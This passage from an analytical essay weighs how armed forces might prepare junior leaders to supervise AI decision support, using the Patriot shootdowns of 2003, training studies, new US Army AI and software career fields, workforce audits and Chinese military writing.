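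Even a large gain in this experiment would not show how much the training helped, because the trained teams would also have the display. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to help the researchers refine the procedure. All the test scenarios would follow shortly after the training, so the experiment could not show whether officers would still remember it at sea six months later.

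According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, budget cuts, smaller crews and more overseas operations had increased the need for training on board ships, and the programme developed an interactive course that sailors could take there at their own pace.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person intervenes. Automatic mode is more automated than the AI decision support systems junior leaders now receive, but a captain who approves every recommendation without checking it is in much the same position as a crew in automatic mode.

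American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot for most of the previous 35 years and took part in the laboratory's investigation.

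In the first case, the system misclassified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In the second case, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the units to prepare, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready fired at once. With no ballistic missile to hit, its interceptor homed in on the F-18.

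Hawley says the officer either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The second shootdown therefore also shows the risk of improvised recalibration. Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible response to the first mistake, but it meant that an ordinary order could now have lethal consequences.

The crews had acted as the Army trained them to. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews, trained them less, and encouraged them to trust the system without question. Training focused on certifying people for duty, and instructors judged them by how well they carried out set drills. Hawley compares such crews to the system's software because both handle familiar situations well and unusual ones badly.

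Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. In 2004, the general in charge of air defence asked for help and described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training can prepare a crew for the minute of panic, but Hawley thinks nobody can stay fully alert through the hours before it. A captain under fire usually has too much happening at once, but a battle manager on a quiet night shift would face similar long boredom that could suddenly turn to panic.

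### What Hawley recommended and what changed

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes his team's recommendations that the Army give operators real control over decisions to fire and reconsider how much expertise they need. He defines expertise as the ability to think critically about a developing situation using deep technical and tactical knowledge. It requires job-focused training, suitable experience, expert guidance and, above all, time. He says research shows that people need several years of full-time work just to become competent.

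His team also tested a new kind of course, based on deliberate practice, with soldiers from an operational unit. In deliberate practice, people work repeatedly on hard cases chosen to stretch their skill and get feedback on each attempt. The article describes the results as positive but gives no figures. Units could later get the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which the team considered more important.

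By 2017 the Army had made some improvements. It accepted that the system could be wrong and added more supervision of decisions to fire. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught soldiers how to query the system's identification of a track. The Army had also added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each shot and serves the same purpose as the improvised standby without its danger. Operators needed extra training for this setting because it changed the procedures for using the equipment.

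Courses were still not much longer, and most of the new material was added to old lessons. The Army continued to move people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially in unscripted situations they had not trained for.

This is some of the most useful evidence on whether such training carries over to new problems, and it is discouraging because it suggests that soldiers who have practised with one kind of machine error may still miss the next kind. But Hawley gives no error rates, so his account doesn't show whether crews made fewer of these mistakes than before. He was also assessing how well the Army had followed his own advice, though others reached similar conclusions about the crews. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the drills, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing later said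 that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Hawley became less optimistic over time. In 2017 he called reliable human supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". He still thought training was essential, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. But he thought that a risk of serious mistakes remains even with training.

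### A two-hour course for Patriot crews

The Army later tested a cheaper way to teach judgment. In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) describe a five-module computer course they developed, which took just over two hours on average. It uses unclassified maps and imaginary attacks to teach new crew members how experts think, without imitating Patriot's controls.

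At each decision point, the user ranks the best three responses, and the software compares the ranking with one agreed by experts. It squares the difference in rank for each option and adds the results. In the researchers' example, the worst possible total is 26. A user who picks the right three responses but reverses the first and third scores 8, about 31 percent of the worst total, which the software labels "related" to the experts' answer. A user who gets the first two right but the third wrong scores 2, about 8 percent, which it labels "similar". The software then explains the experts' reasoning, but gives less help in the harder modules.

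Twenty soldiers took the course. Afterwards they rated their skills in 11 areas on a scale from 0 to 7, both as they remembered them from before the course and as they were now. The ratings rose in every area, and the rise was statistically significant in six.

| Skill | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting work and task priorities | 3.94 | 4.89 | Yes |
| Setting priorities among targets | 4.28 | 5.06 | Yes |
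| Anticipating what hostile aircraft intend | 4.44 | 5.22 | Yes |
| Knowing when to change the system's settings | 4.00 | 4.56 | No |
| Countering wrong classifications by the system | 3.72 | 4.33 | Narrowly not |

Ratings for setting priorities rose the most, by almost one point. The course accounted for about a third of the variation in those ratings after allowing for stable differences between soldiers. Countering wrong classifications, the skill that mattered most in 2003, improved by 0.61 points. This gain was not statistically significant, but it was close in size to some that were, so the result does not show that the course failed to teach the skill.

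The study is weak evidence of better performance, though. The soldiers rated themselves and gave both ratings after the course, when people tend to believe their time was well spent. There was no comparison group. The researchers also made 11 comparisons, and none of the gains would remain significant under the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons.

The soldiers' test scores cannot show whether the training helped, because the modules became harder. The average fell from 76 percent in the first module to 64 percent in the second, and was 53, 42 and 48 percent in the three advanced scenarios. Graves and colleagues did not test the soldiers again later or on a real Patriot system.

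Fifteen of the 20 soldiers said that their unit's earlier training had often or always focused on remembering and understanding procedures. More than ten years after the shootdowns, only six said that it had always prepared them to counter wrong classifications, and three said that it never had.

Still, the soldiers found most of the course useful without a realistic copy of the equipment. If a plain laptop exercise can teach the thinking, an infantry company could run one in a classroom, and instructors would not have to rebuild it each time the real software changed.

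### Teaching people to catch a machine's mistakes

The main reason to expose people to errors in training is that they see few of them in normal use. If an aid makes one mistake in 100 outputs, a captain who checks 300 will see about three, while an instructor can plant ten in an afternoon. This exposure also fits Hawley's view that crews must learn from experience when to trust a system and when to look more closely.

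However, the instructor teaches trainees how often to expect a mistake. Someone who trains with an aid that is wrong a quarter of the time may waste minutes checking one that is nearly always right. It would be better to vary the error rate with conditions that a leader can recognise, such as snow or jamming, so that trainees learn to adjust their trust and not just lower it. The instructor should also include at least one kind of failure that trainees have not been told about, since Patriot crews did badly when tests departed from the script.

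Experiencing failure can also raise people's confidence without improving their skill, and this may be all that happened to the air traffic controllers who used imperfect software.

Having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's advice also sounds promising. Talbert recommends this for strike decisions because people tend to shift their judgment towards a confidence score, but he reports no trial. The West Point experiment cannot show whether the method works, since all the cadets answered before receiving advice. A new trial could easily test it by showing half the participants the advice from the start. If each first judgment takes ten seconds, the method adds about 11 minutes to 67 alerts, so a captain might use it only for alerts that could lead to a strike.

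Short AI literacy courses might make some junior leaders worse at resisting bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a modest background in AI relied on it more than those with almost none. Their finding comes from comparing people with different backgrounds, so it does not show what a course would do. It is still a good reason to test graduates on what they do when the AI is wrong, rather than on how much they say they trust it. The examinations that CSET wants could include planted errors as well as questions about how AI works.

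A wargame with a faulty aid would come closest to the real job, and Hochfellner's planning exercises could easily include one. To measure whether training helps, researchers would need more people than the Navy's eight teams or the Army's 20 soldiers. Suppose a course halves the share of wrong advice that leaders follow, from 18 percent to 9, which is roughly the gap between the matched civilians and the West Point cadets. A trial would need about 225 pieces of wrong advice in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. If each leader receives five, the trial needs 45 trained leaders and 45 untrained ones, and more if the same people tend to make the same mistakes.

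Researchers would also have to test both groups again after several months, preferably with a different aid. Otherwise they could not tell whether leaders had learned to question machines in general or only to spot the tricks in one exercise.

### Losing the practice that builds judgment

Junior leaders gain much of their judgment by doing work that AI can now do for them. A lieutenant who has misjudged how long a platoon takes to cross a ploughed field will judge it better next time. If software always supplies the estimate, the lieutenant may never make that mistake and learn from it.

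Augier and Porchia describe three forms of this problem, taken from a recent medical paper. De-skilling is losing a skill, never-skilling is failing to develop it, and mis-skilling is learning to do something wrongly because the AI does it wrongly. A captain who learned to plan without AI mainly risks de-skilling, and can probably recover the skill with practice. A new lieutenant risks never-skilling, which is more serious because the lieutenant has no earlier skill to recover when the network fails. Mis-skilling could also occur. In one Air Force experiment, software chose infrared-guided weapons without allowing for cloud, and a junior officer who often sees such choices could learn to make the same mistake.

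They also cite research from civilian education. One study found that people who write with language models risk mental laziness because they engage less with the task. Another concluded that AI on its own can reduce how much learners remember, and that teachers need to stay active in the process. Research on science and engineering courses warns against mistaking good short-term performance for learning, which military instructors could easily do. A lieutenant who produces an excellent plan with AI on the last day of a course may have learned less than a classmate who produced a mediocre one without it.

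Aviation has a longer history of automation. Hawley says that relying too much on automated flight controls has significantly weakened some pilots' basic flying skills. People who supervise automation are also slower to notice an abnormal situation and to take over once they do. He doubts simulators can fully solve this, because the situations where people most need their skills are the hardest to reproduce.

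This evidence makes the danger credible, but it doesn't show how quickly an infantry officer would lose tactical judgment, or how much of it they would lose. Skills such as reading a map, moving a platoon and deciding whether to fire may fade at very different rates.

The amount of lost practice is easier to estimate. Suppose a platoon leader spends 18 months in the job and makes one tactical plan a week, about 78 plans. If software drafts nine out of ten, the platoon leader makes about eight from scratch. If the battalion requires every fourth plan to be made without software, the number rises to nearly 20. Planning without software takes longer and may produce some worse plans in training, but the unit will find out whether it can manage without the system.

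How people use the software also matters. The staff of the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division made their own plans and had AI write them up, so they typed less but still did the thinking. A lieutenant could make a plan first and then use the software to look for weaknesses in it. AI used this way might even provide more practice than before, since it can simulate the enemy or generate a new problem whenever a platoon has a spare hour.

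Instructors also need the skills they are supposed to preserve. Macaskill warns that the force loses experience when people who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan retire. Armies would be wise to use officers who learned to plan and fight before AI decision support arrived as teachers while they are still available.

### How far Johnson is right about training

Training is most likely to help with the first of Johnson's three tasks, judging whether outputs are reliable. The Navy researchers say their training improved decisions under stress, but the Navy's clearest measured gains came from a better display. The Patriot soldiers thought they had become slightly better at countering wrong classifications. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but selection may explain the difference. None of this gives a reliable figure for how much training improves a junior leader's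 ability to catch an AI system's mistakes.

There is less evidence on training for ethical judgment. The Navy scored its teams partly on whether they followed the rules of engagement, and its debriefings gave them a chance to think through hard cases before they faced one. But ethical judgment involves more than following those rules. Neither the Navy nor the Patriot researchers asked trained leaders to weigh harm to civilians against a military advantage, and both worked mainly with aircraft and missiles on a screen.

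In the closest result on recalibration, Patriot soldiers showed a small, statistically uncertain gain in knowing when to change the system's settings. The study did not test whether they could change the right setting. The shootdown of the F-18 shows why such a test matters, and Weapon Safe suggests that a well-designed setting may help more than a lesson about a dangerous workaround.

Johnson claims that training is unlikely to solve the problem. If he means that armed forces probably won't provide enough of the right kind, the Patriot case supports him. The Army had an early warning, two shootdowns, an official inquiry and detailed advice, but 14 years later it had mostly added new material to old courses. He may instead mean that junior leaders cannot learn these tasks even with good training. The Patriot case does not show this, because the Army never gave its crews the years of demanding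 practice that Hawley recommended.

Those years are probably the greatest obstacle. The soldiers who took the Patriot computer course had spent an average of less than 15 months in their current jobs, and 11 of the 20 had spent six months or less. Unless armed forces keep people in such jobs for longer, many will leave before they become good at them.

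## Recruitment, selection and specialist posts

Keeping people in a job for longer takes years to pay off, so armed forces also look for people who already have some of the skills. They can select junior commanders for different abilities, recruit technical specialists to support them, or retain the few people who understand both combat and software. A better-chosen commander has the same work but copes with it more easily. A specialist takes over part of the work, though the commander must still explain the problem and understand the answer. Someone who knows both fields can skip much of that explaining.

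Johnson dismisses recruitment and training together, without distinguishing between them. Elsewhere he mentions recruitment as one way to keep machine prediction separate from human judgment, but he expects automation bias, bureaucratic inertia and the pressure to move first to blur the distinction anyway. If he is right, good recruits will pick up the bad habits of the organisation they join, but some may still handle the cognitive load much better than others.

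### Choosing different junior commanders

Krulak wanted the Marine Corps to recruit for character. An army that gives its leaders AI might also want people who can keep several facts in mind and who ask for evidence when rushed. Asking candidates how much they trust AI would reveal little, because the West Point cadets' stated trust was a poor guide to how they treated its advice. A modest knowledge of AI is also a doubtful reason to select someone, since it went with heavier reliance on AI in Horowitz and Kahn's study.

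A useful test would have to measure behaviour. Candidates could make timed decisions while answering a radio, with advice that is sometimes wrong. Examiners would need to count how often candidates reject good advice as well as how often they follow bad advice, because a candidate who ignored all the advice would get a perfect score if examiners counted only the second.

Such a test would also have to be long, because ten pieces of wrong advice would often be too few to tell two candidates apart, even if one followed wrong advice twice as often as the other. Suppose one follows 9 percent of wrong advice and the other follows 18 percent, roughly the rates for the West Point cadets and the civilians matched with them. The first would have a 39 percent chance of rejecting all ten pieces, and the second would have a 14 percent chance.

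Personnel psychologists use a simple formula to estimate what a selection test can achieve:

average improvement = r × i × s

Here r is the correlation between test scores and later performance, i is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen candidates' average score exceeds the average for all candidates, and s is the standard deviation of performance among all candidates. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.3, and candidates follow 18 percent of wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the army takes only the top third, i is about 1.09 and the chosen candidates will follow about 15 percent of wrong advice. If the army needs four out of every five candidates, i falls to 0.35 and those chosen will follow about 17 percent.

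An army needs thousands of squad and platoon leaders, so it can rarely turn away two-thirds of candidates. A test like this would be more useful for filling a small number of demanding posts, such as air battle manager. Even for those posts, somebody would first have to measure the correlation by testing candidates and then watching them work with a faulty aid months later. The correlation cannot be calculated from the West Point study because it was a single short survey.

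A selection board that gives more weight to scepticism about software must give less to something else, such as the ability to lead frightened people, unless the same candidates are good at both.

### The US Army's specialist posts

On 31 October 2025 the Army created a career field for officers in AI and machine learning, coded 49B. According to DefenseScoop (2025), officers with a few years of service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and those selected would change specialism by 1 October. It was unclear how many officers the Army wanted.

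The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) announces a career field whose officers will receive graduate-level training and practical experience of building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. It lists faster battlefield decisions as the first use, followed by logistics and robotics. The Army favours applicants with advanced academic and technical backgrounds, which makes sense for people who will build systems. The announcement does not specify whether these officers will serve in battalions, divisions or laboratories. Those who changed specialism on schedule may still be in training, so the field has probably done little to help company commanders so far.

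In December 2025 the Army was still exploring whether to open 49B to warrant officers, technical experts who rank between sergeants and commissioned officers and usually stay in one specialism. It moved faster with Functional Area 28, a separate software field with posts for both officers and warrant officers. *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers* (Morris, 2026) describes a group of at least seven sergeants who completed warrant officer candidate school on 10 June 2026. The Army chose them through several rounds of interviews that covered their military records, civilian experience and technical aptitude, then gave them 12 months of training and practical work in a software team.

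One of the seven, DJ Barroga, spends his time talking to soldiers to find out what they need. He works out whether they have a software problem or a procedural one, and reports to their battalion or company commander. Sometimes he has to tell a commander that the soldiers "are having a totally different issue" from the one the commander described. He expects commanders to take him more seriously now that he is a warrant officer. Rank would matter in the same way for a specialist who has to tell a captain that the detector has stopped working properly.

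This contact between a technical specialist and company commanders is unusually direct, but it takes place well before any fighting. An office reviews problems from across the Army and assigns some of them to Barroga's team. Better software may save a captain much effort later, but under this arrangement the captain has nobody to call if it starts to snow during an operation.

The Army has also created a post for robotics technicians, who will advise commanders on using autonomous systems in operations, as Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*. A commander with such an adviser may spend less time deciding which machine to send where, but someone must still judge whether the machine's camera footage shows what it appears to show.

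The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, has approved a plan to attract and develop AI talent "at the speed of industry", according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce*. Airforce Technology reports that the plan puts proven skills ahead of course completion for people whose jobs involve AI. This emphasis on skills addresses a weakness Hawley found in Patriot training, but it will help only if units test those skills under realistic conditions.

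Conscription lets Israel test a large share of its school-leavers and send the strongest in mathematics and science to technical units, which a volunteer force cannot do. Its Talpiot programme, founded in 1979, puts a few dozen recruits a year through a science degree before they serve, mostly in research and development. This system gives Israel many young specialists, but it tends to concentrate them in intelligence and development units rather than in infantry companies. If the Israeli intelligence officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target was right, a supply of good engineers also does not guarantee careful checking.

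### Technology executives in uniform

Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, recruits at a senior level. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. The Army had not yet identified their projects, according to Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually do* (2025).

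Three more executives joined on 10 June 2026, from Cloudflare, Sutter Hill Ventures and the founding team of Facebook's AI research group. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) describes members as part-time advisers to senior leaders. It credits the first four with influencing work on munitions supply, industrial investment, autonomous systems and defence against drones. The Army has also cut the time needed to bring in skilled civilians as officers from more than 18 months to about six. This could eventually matter more than the detachment if it also brings in less senior engineers.

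DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that the first four executives helped to develop a scheme that places software developers with operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, according to Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer. The article also notes that the Army gave few details of the executives' work. The scheme is their most relevant result for junior commanders, though an indirect one, because a company commander is much more likely to benefit from one of those developers than from an executive who advises generals part-time.

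The executives also have a financial stake in companies that sell to the armed forces. Some of the nearly two dozen people who spoke anonymously to Military.com about the detachment worried about this. The Army says members must disclose their finances, have lawyers review each task and stay out of any matter that affects their interests. According to Miller, Sankar may not work on AI programmes in his reserve role, though he has helped manage talent. The restriction is sensible, since Palantir makes Maven, but it means the Army cannot use him in uniform on the subject he knows best.

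### How far down the specialists reach

Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, says the Army does not yet have people with the skills to train and fine-tune models, run data centres and deploy AI across a large organisation. He adds that retraining existing staff does not in itself create expertise, which takes time. In ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps*, which draws on his FedScoop interview, he says that AI is quick to deploy at a home base with cloud access but gets harder to deploy at each lower level of command. His account deserves some weight because an official has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in his own organisation, except perhaps to get more staff.

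Arithmetic suggests why specialists tend to stay at higher levels. Suppose an army has 30 brigades, each with three battalions of four companies. Suppose also that a specialist spends half a career in one of these units and the rest on courses, in development teams or on a staff, and that 15 percent of specialists leave the army each year.

| One specialist for each | Posts to fill | Trained people needed | New people needed each year |
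|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 30 | 60 | 9 |
| Battalion | 90 | 180 | 27 |
| Company | 360 | 720 | 108 |

A programme that produced seven people a year could not quite supply the brigades. That figure counts only the software warrant officers named in one photograph, and the Army has other sources of talent, so the comparison gives a sense of scale but does not predict a shortage. Better retention would also reduce the intake needed to keep a specialist in every company, from 108 new people a year to 72 if only 10 percent left each year.

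A specialist at battalion is a reasonable compromise on a quiet day. Suppose each of the four companies asks one question an hour and each question takes an average of four minutes to answer. Under the assumptions of the earlier queue model, a company will wait an average of about five and a half minutes for its answer. If each company asks three questions an hour during an attack, the average wait rises to 20 minutes. A mortar crew that moves within five minutes will be gone by then. Battalion specialists are therefore most useful before the fight, when they can test settings and prepare the cards that show captains which to use.

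CSET proposes a Responsible AI officer in every unit, which would bring help closer. If the post worked like that of an existing safety officer, it could be an extra duty for someone already in the company. That would take some of the load off the captain, but the lieutenant or sergeant given the duty would also be busy in a firefight.

At any level, a specialist can help most with recalibration and judging whether an alert is reliable, and least with the ethical decision, which stays with the captain.

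### Counting the AI workforce

The Pentagon has to know who its AI specialists are and where they work before it can place them where commanders need them. *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon could not identify or locate them. The department had described the tasks that AI workers do and identified some occupations that involve them, including computer scientist. However, it had not assigned responsibility or set a timetable for marking the relevant posts in its personnel databases, creating a system of qualifications and updating its guidance.

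Without those markings, the Pentagon cannot reliably count its vacant AI posts or see whether its experts are clustered in headquarters. A general who wanted to know how many battalions had someone able to test a detector would probably have to survey them. The Pentagon had already made AI expertise a strategic priority in 2018, and a national commission concluded in 2021 that the lack of talent was among the greatest obstacles to being ready for AI by 2025.

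GAO made three recommendations. In August 2024 the Pentagon said it would mark the posts by September 2026, if it received more money, and finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information, and GAO still listed those two recommendations as open. GAO considered the third, on making personnel plans consistent, partly addressed. One plan still used both "innovation workforce" and "digital talent" for groups that included AI workers. The first target date has now passed. The new 49B field does not by itself meet that target, because it covers only some Army officers and leaves out civilians and people like the maintenance officer in the 82nd Airborne Division who built AI tools on top of his normal job.

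Congress has pressed the Pentagon for information about its AI workforce for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that a law for the 2022 financial year required the Pentagon to assess gaps in AI skills and set targets for recruiting and training. In June 2026 the paper still suggested that Congress ask how the department plans to recruit, train and keep AI staff, and what mix of soldiers, civilians and contractors it wants. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 put planned AI spending at $58.5 billion.

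Civilian staff cuts in 2025 make it less clear how many AI experts the Pentagon has. GAO has since recommended that the department collect lessons from that year's hiring freeze and paid resignation offers, and the department agreed. The recommendation covers the whole civilian workforce, so it does not show how many AI experts left. The department may have trouble finding out if it has not recorded which posts are AI posts.

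The Congressional Research Service warns that contractors can fill gaps in the short term but may take their knowledge with them when they leave. For example, a captain may have no one to ask about a detector's trouble with snow after the engineer who understood it moves to another contract.

### People who understand both sides

Pentagon leaders often call for "dual-lingual" officers who understand both technology and military operations. Probasco found that the few people behind the 18th Airborne Corps's version of Maven also understood contracting, and calls them "trilingual" leaders.

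Colonel Joe O'Callaghan ran the work at the corps. He had enlisted in the Navy before becoming an Army artillery officer, and had coordinated artillery and air support for both a battalion and a multinational task force. Colleagues told Probasco that he knew what AI could and could not do and how to move quickly through the Army's contracting rules. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, started the programme from the Pentagon. He had written about how human and computer analysis could complement each other, and he traced his buying strategy to a job overseeing acquisition officers. Artillery officers had often lacked easy access to satellite images. The two men's combination of skills helped them see that AI could close this gap and get the software built.

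They also had powerful support. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, gave Cukor a mandate and a budget. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently it found and struck targets, not by whether the developers met a schedule. Officers with the same knowledge but without such superiors might have achieved much less. Probasco studied one successful programme, so we cannot tell from her account how many similar officers tried and failed.

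Armed forces are unlikely to recruit many leaders who understand combat, software and contracting. O'Callaghan and Cukor each acquired that knowledge over a long career, in jobs that do not usually follow one another. A force could produce more such leaders by posting a promising captain to a software team for a year, then to a contracting office, and then back to a combat unit. But each move would shorten the captain's time in command, and short postings are already a problem.

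A company commander needs less than this. Contracting skill is of no use under fire, and a captain needs only enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad output and describe it to someone who can fix it. O'Callaghan and Cukor worked at corps and Pentagon level, where they could reduce the load on many captains at once by improving the system.

Creating specialist careers may even reduce the number of junior commanders who understand both combat and AI. An infantry captain who moves to 49B brings combat experience to the people who build AI, but is then less likely to command infantry again. However, Howard Brewington, a senior official at the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence, said the Army was losing sergeants with software skills to industry before Functional Area 28 existed. He told Morris that soldiers will stay "forever" if their job fits the Army's needs, their skills and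 their wishes. That seems optimistic, since a new career path cannot by itself match a technology company's salary. Still, the Army is better off if a sergeant becomes a specialist than if that sergeant leaves.

### China's hope of compensating for weak commanders

In China, official military writers have complained for about a decade of the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand a superior's intent, decide what to do, deploy their forces or deal with surprises. Mission command relies on officers having nearly the same abilities. Some Chinese authors hope that AI will make up for the failings of weak junior leaders, while Johnson worries that it will overload capable ones.

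Johnson describes a 2022 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, which predicts that AI will automate the OODA loop in the command of autonomous weapons and drive a wider trend towards machines taking over human observation, judgment, prediction and action. The article still stresses training and human-machine teamwork. Johnson criticises both the article and a Pentagon plan for faster command for ignoring the strategic consequences.

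Neither kind of Chinese writing is good evidence of how Chinese units perform. The "five incapables" is a slogan used to urge officers to improve, and it doesn't measure how many of them fall short. A prediction of automation in an article doesn't prove that a company commander has the software or that it works.

AI decision support could plausibly help poor commanders more than good ones. Suppose a system gives the right advice 90 percent of the time. A poor commander who is right half the time alone and always follows the advice would improve by 40 percentage points, to 90 percent. A good commander who is right 85 percent of the time alone, corrects half of the system's errors and never rejects good advice would improve by 10 points, to 95 percent.

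If deception then cuts the system's accuracy to 30 percent, the poor commander will be right only 30 percent of the time, which is worse than with no system. The good commander will still be right 65 percent of the time, and could return to 85 percent by noticing the problem and ignoring the system. A commander who judges situations poorly, the first weakness named in the slogan, will struggle to notice that the system's assessment is wrong. Without AI, weak commanders make different mistakes from one another, but if they all follow the same system, an enemy who learns to deceive it can mislead them all at once.
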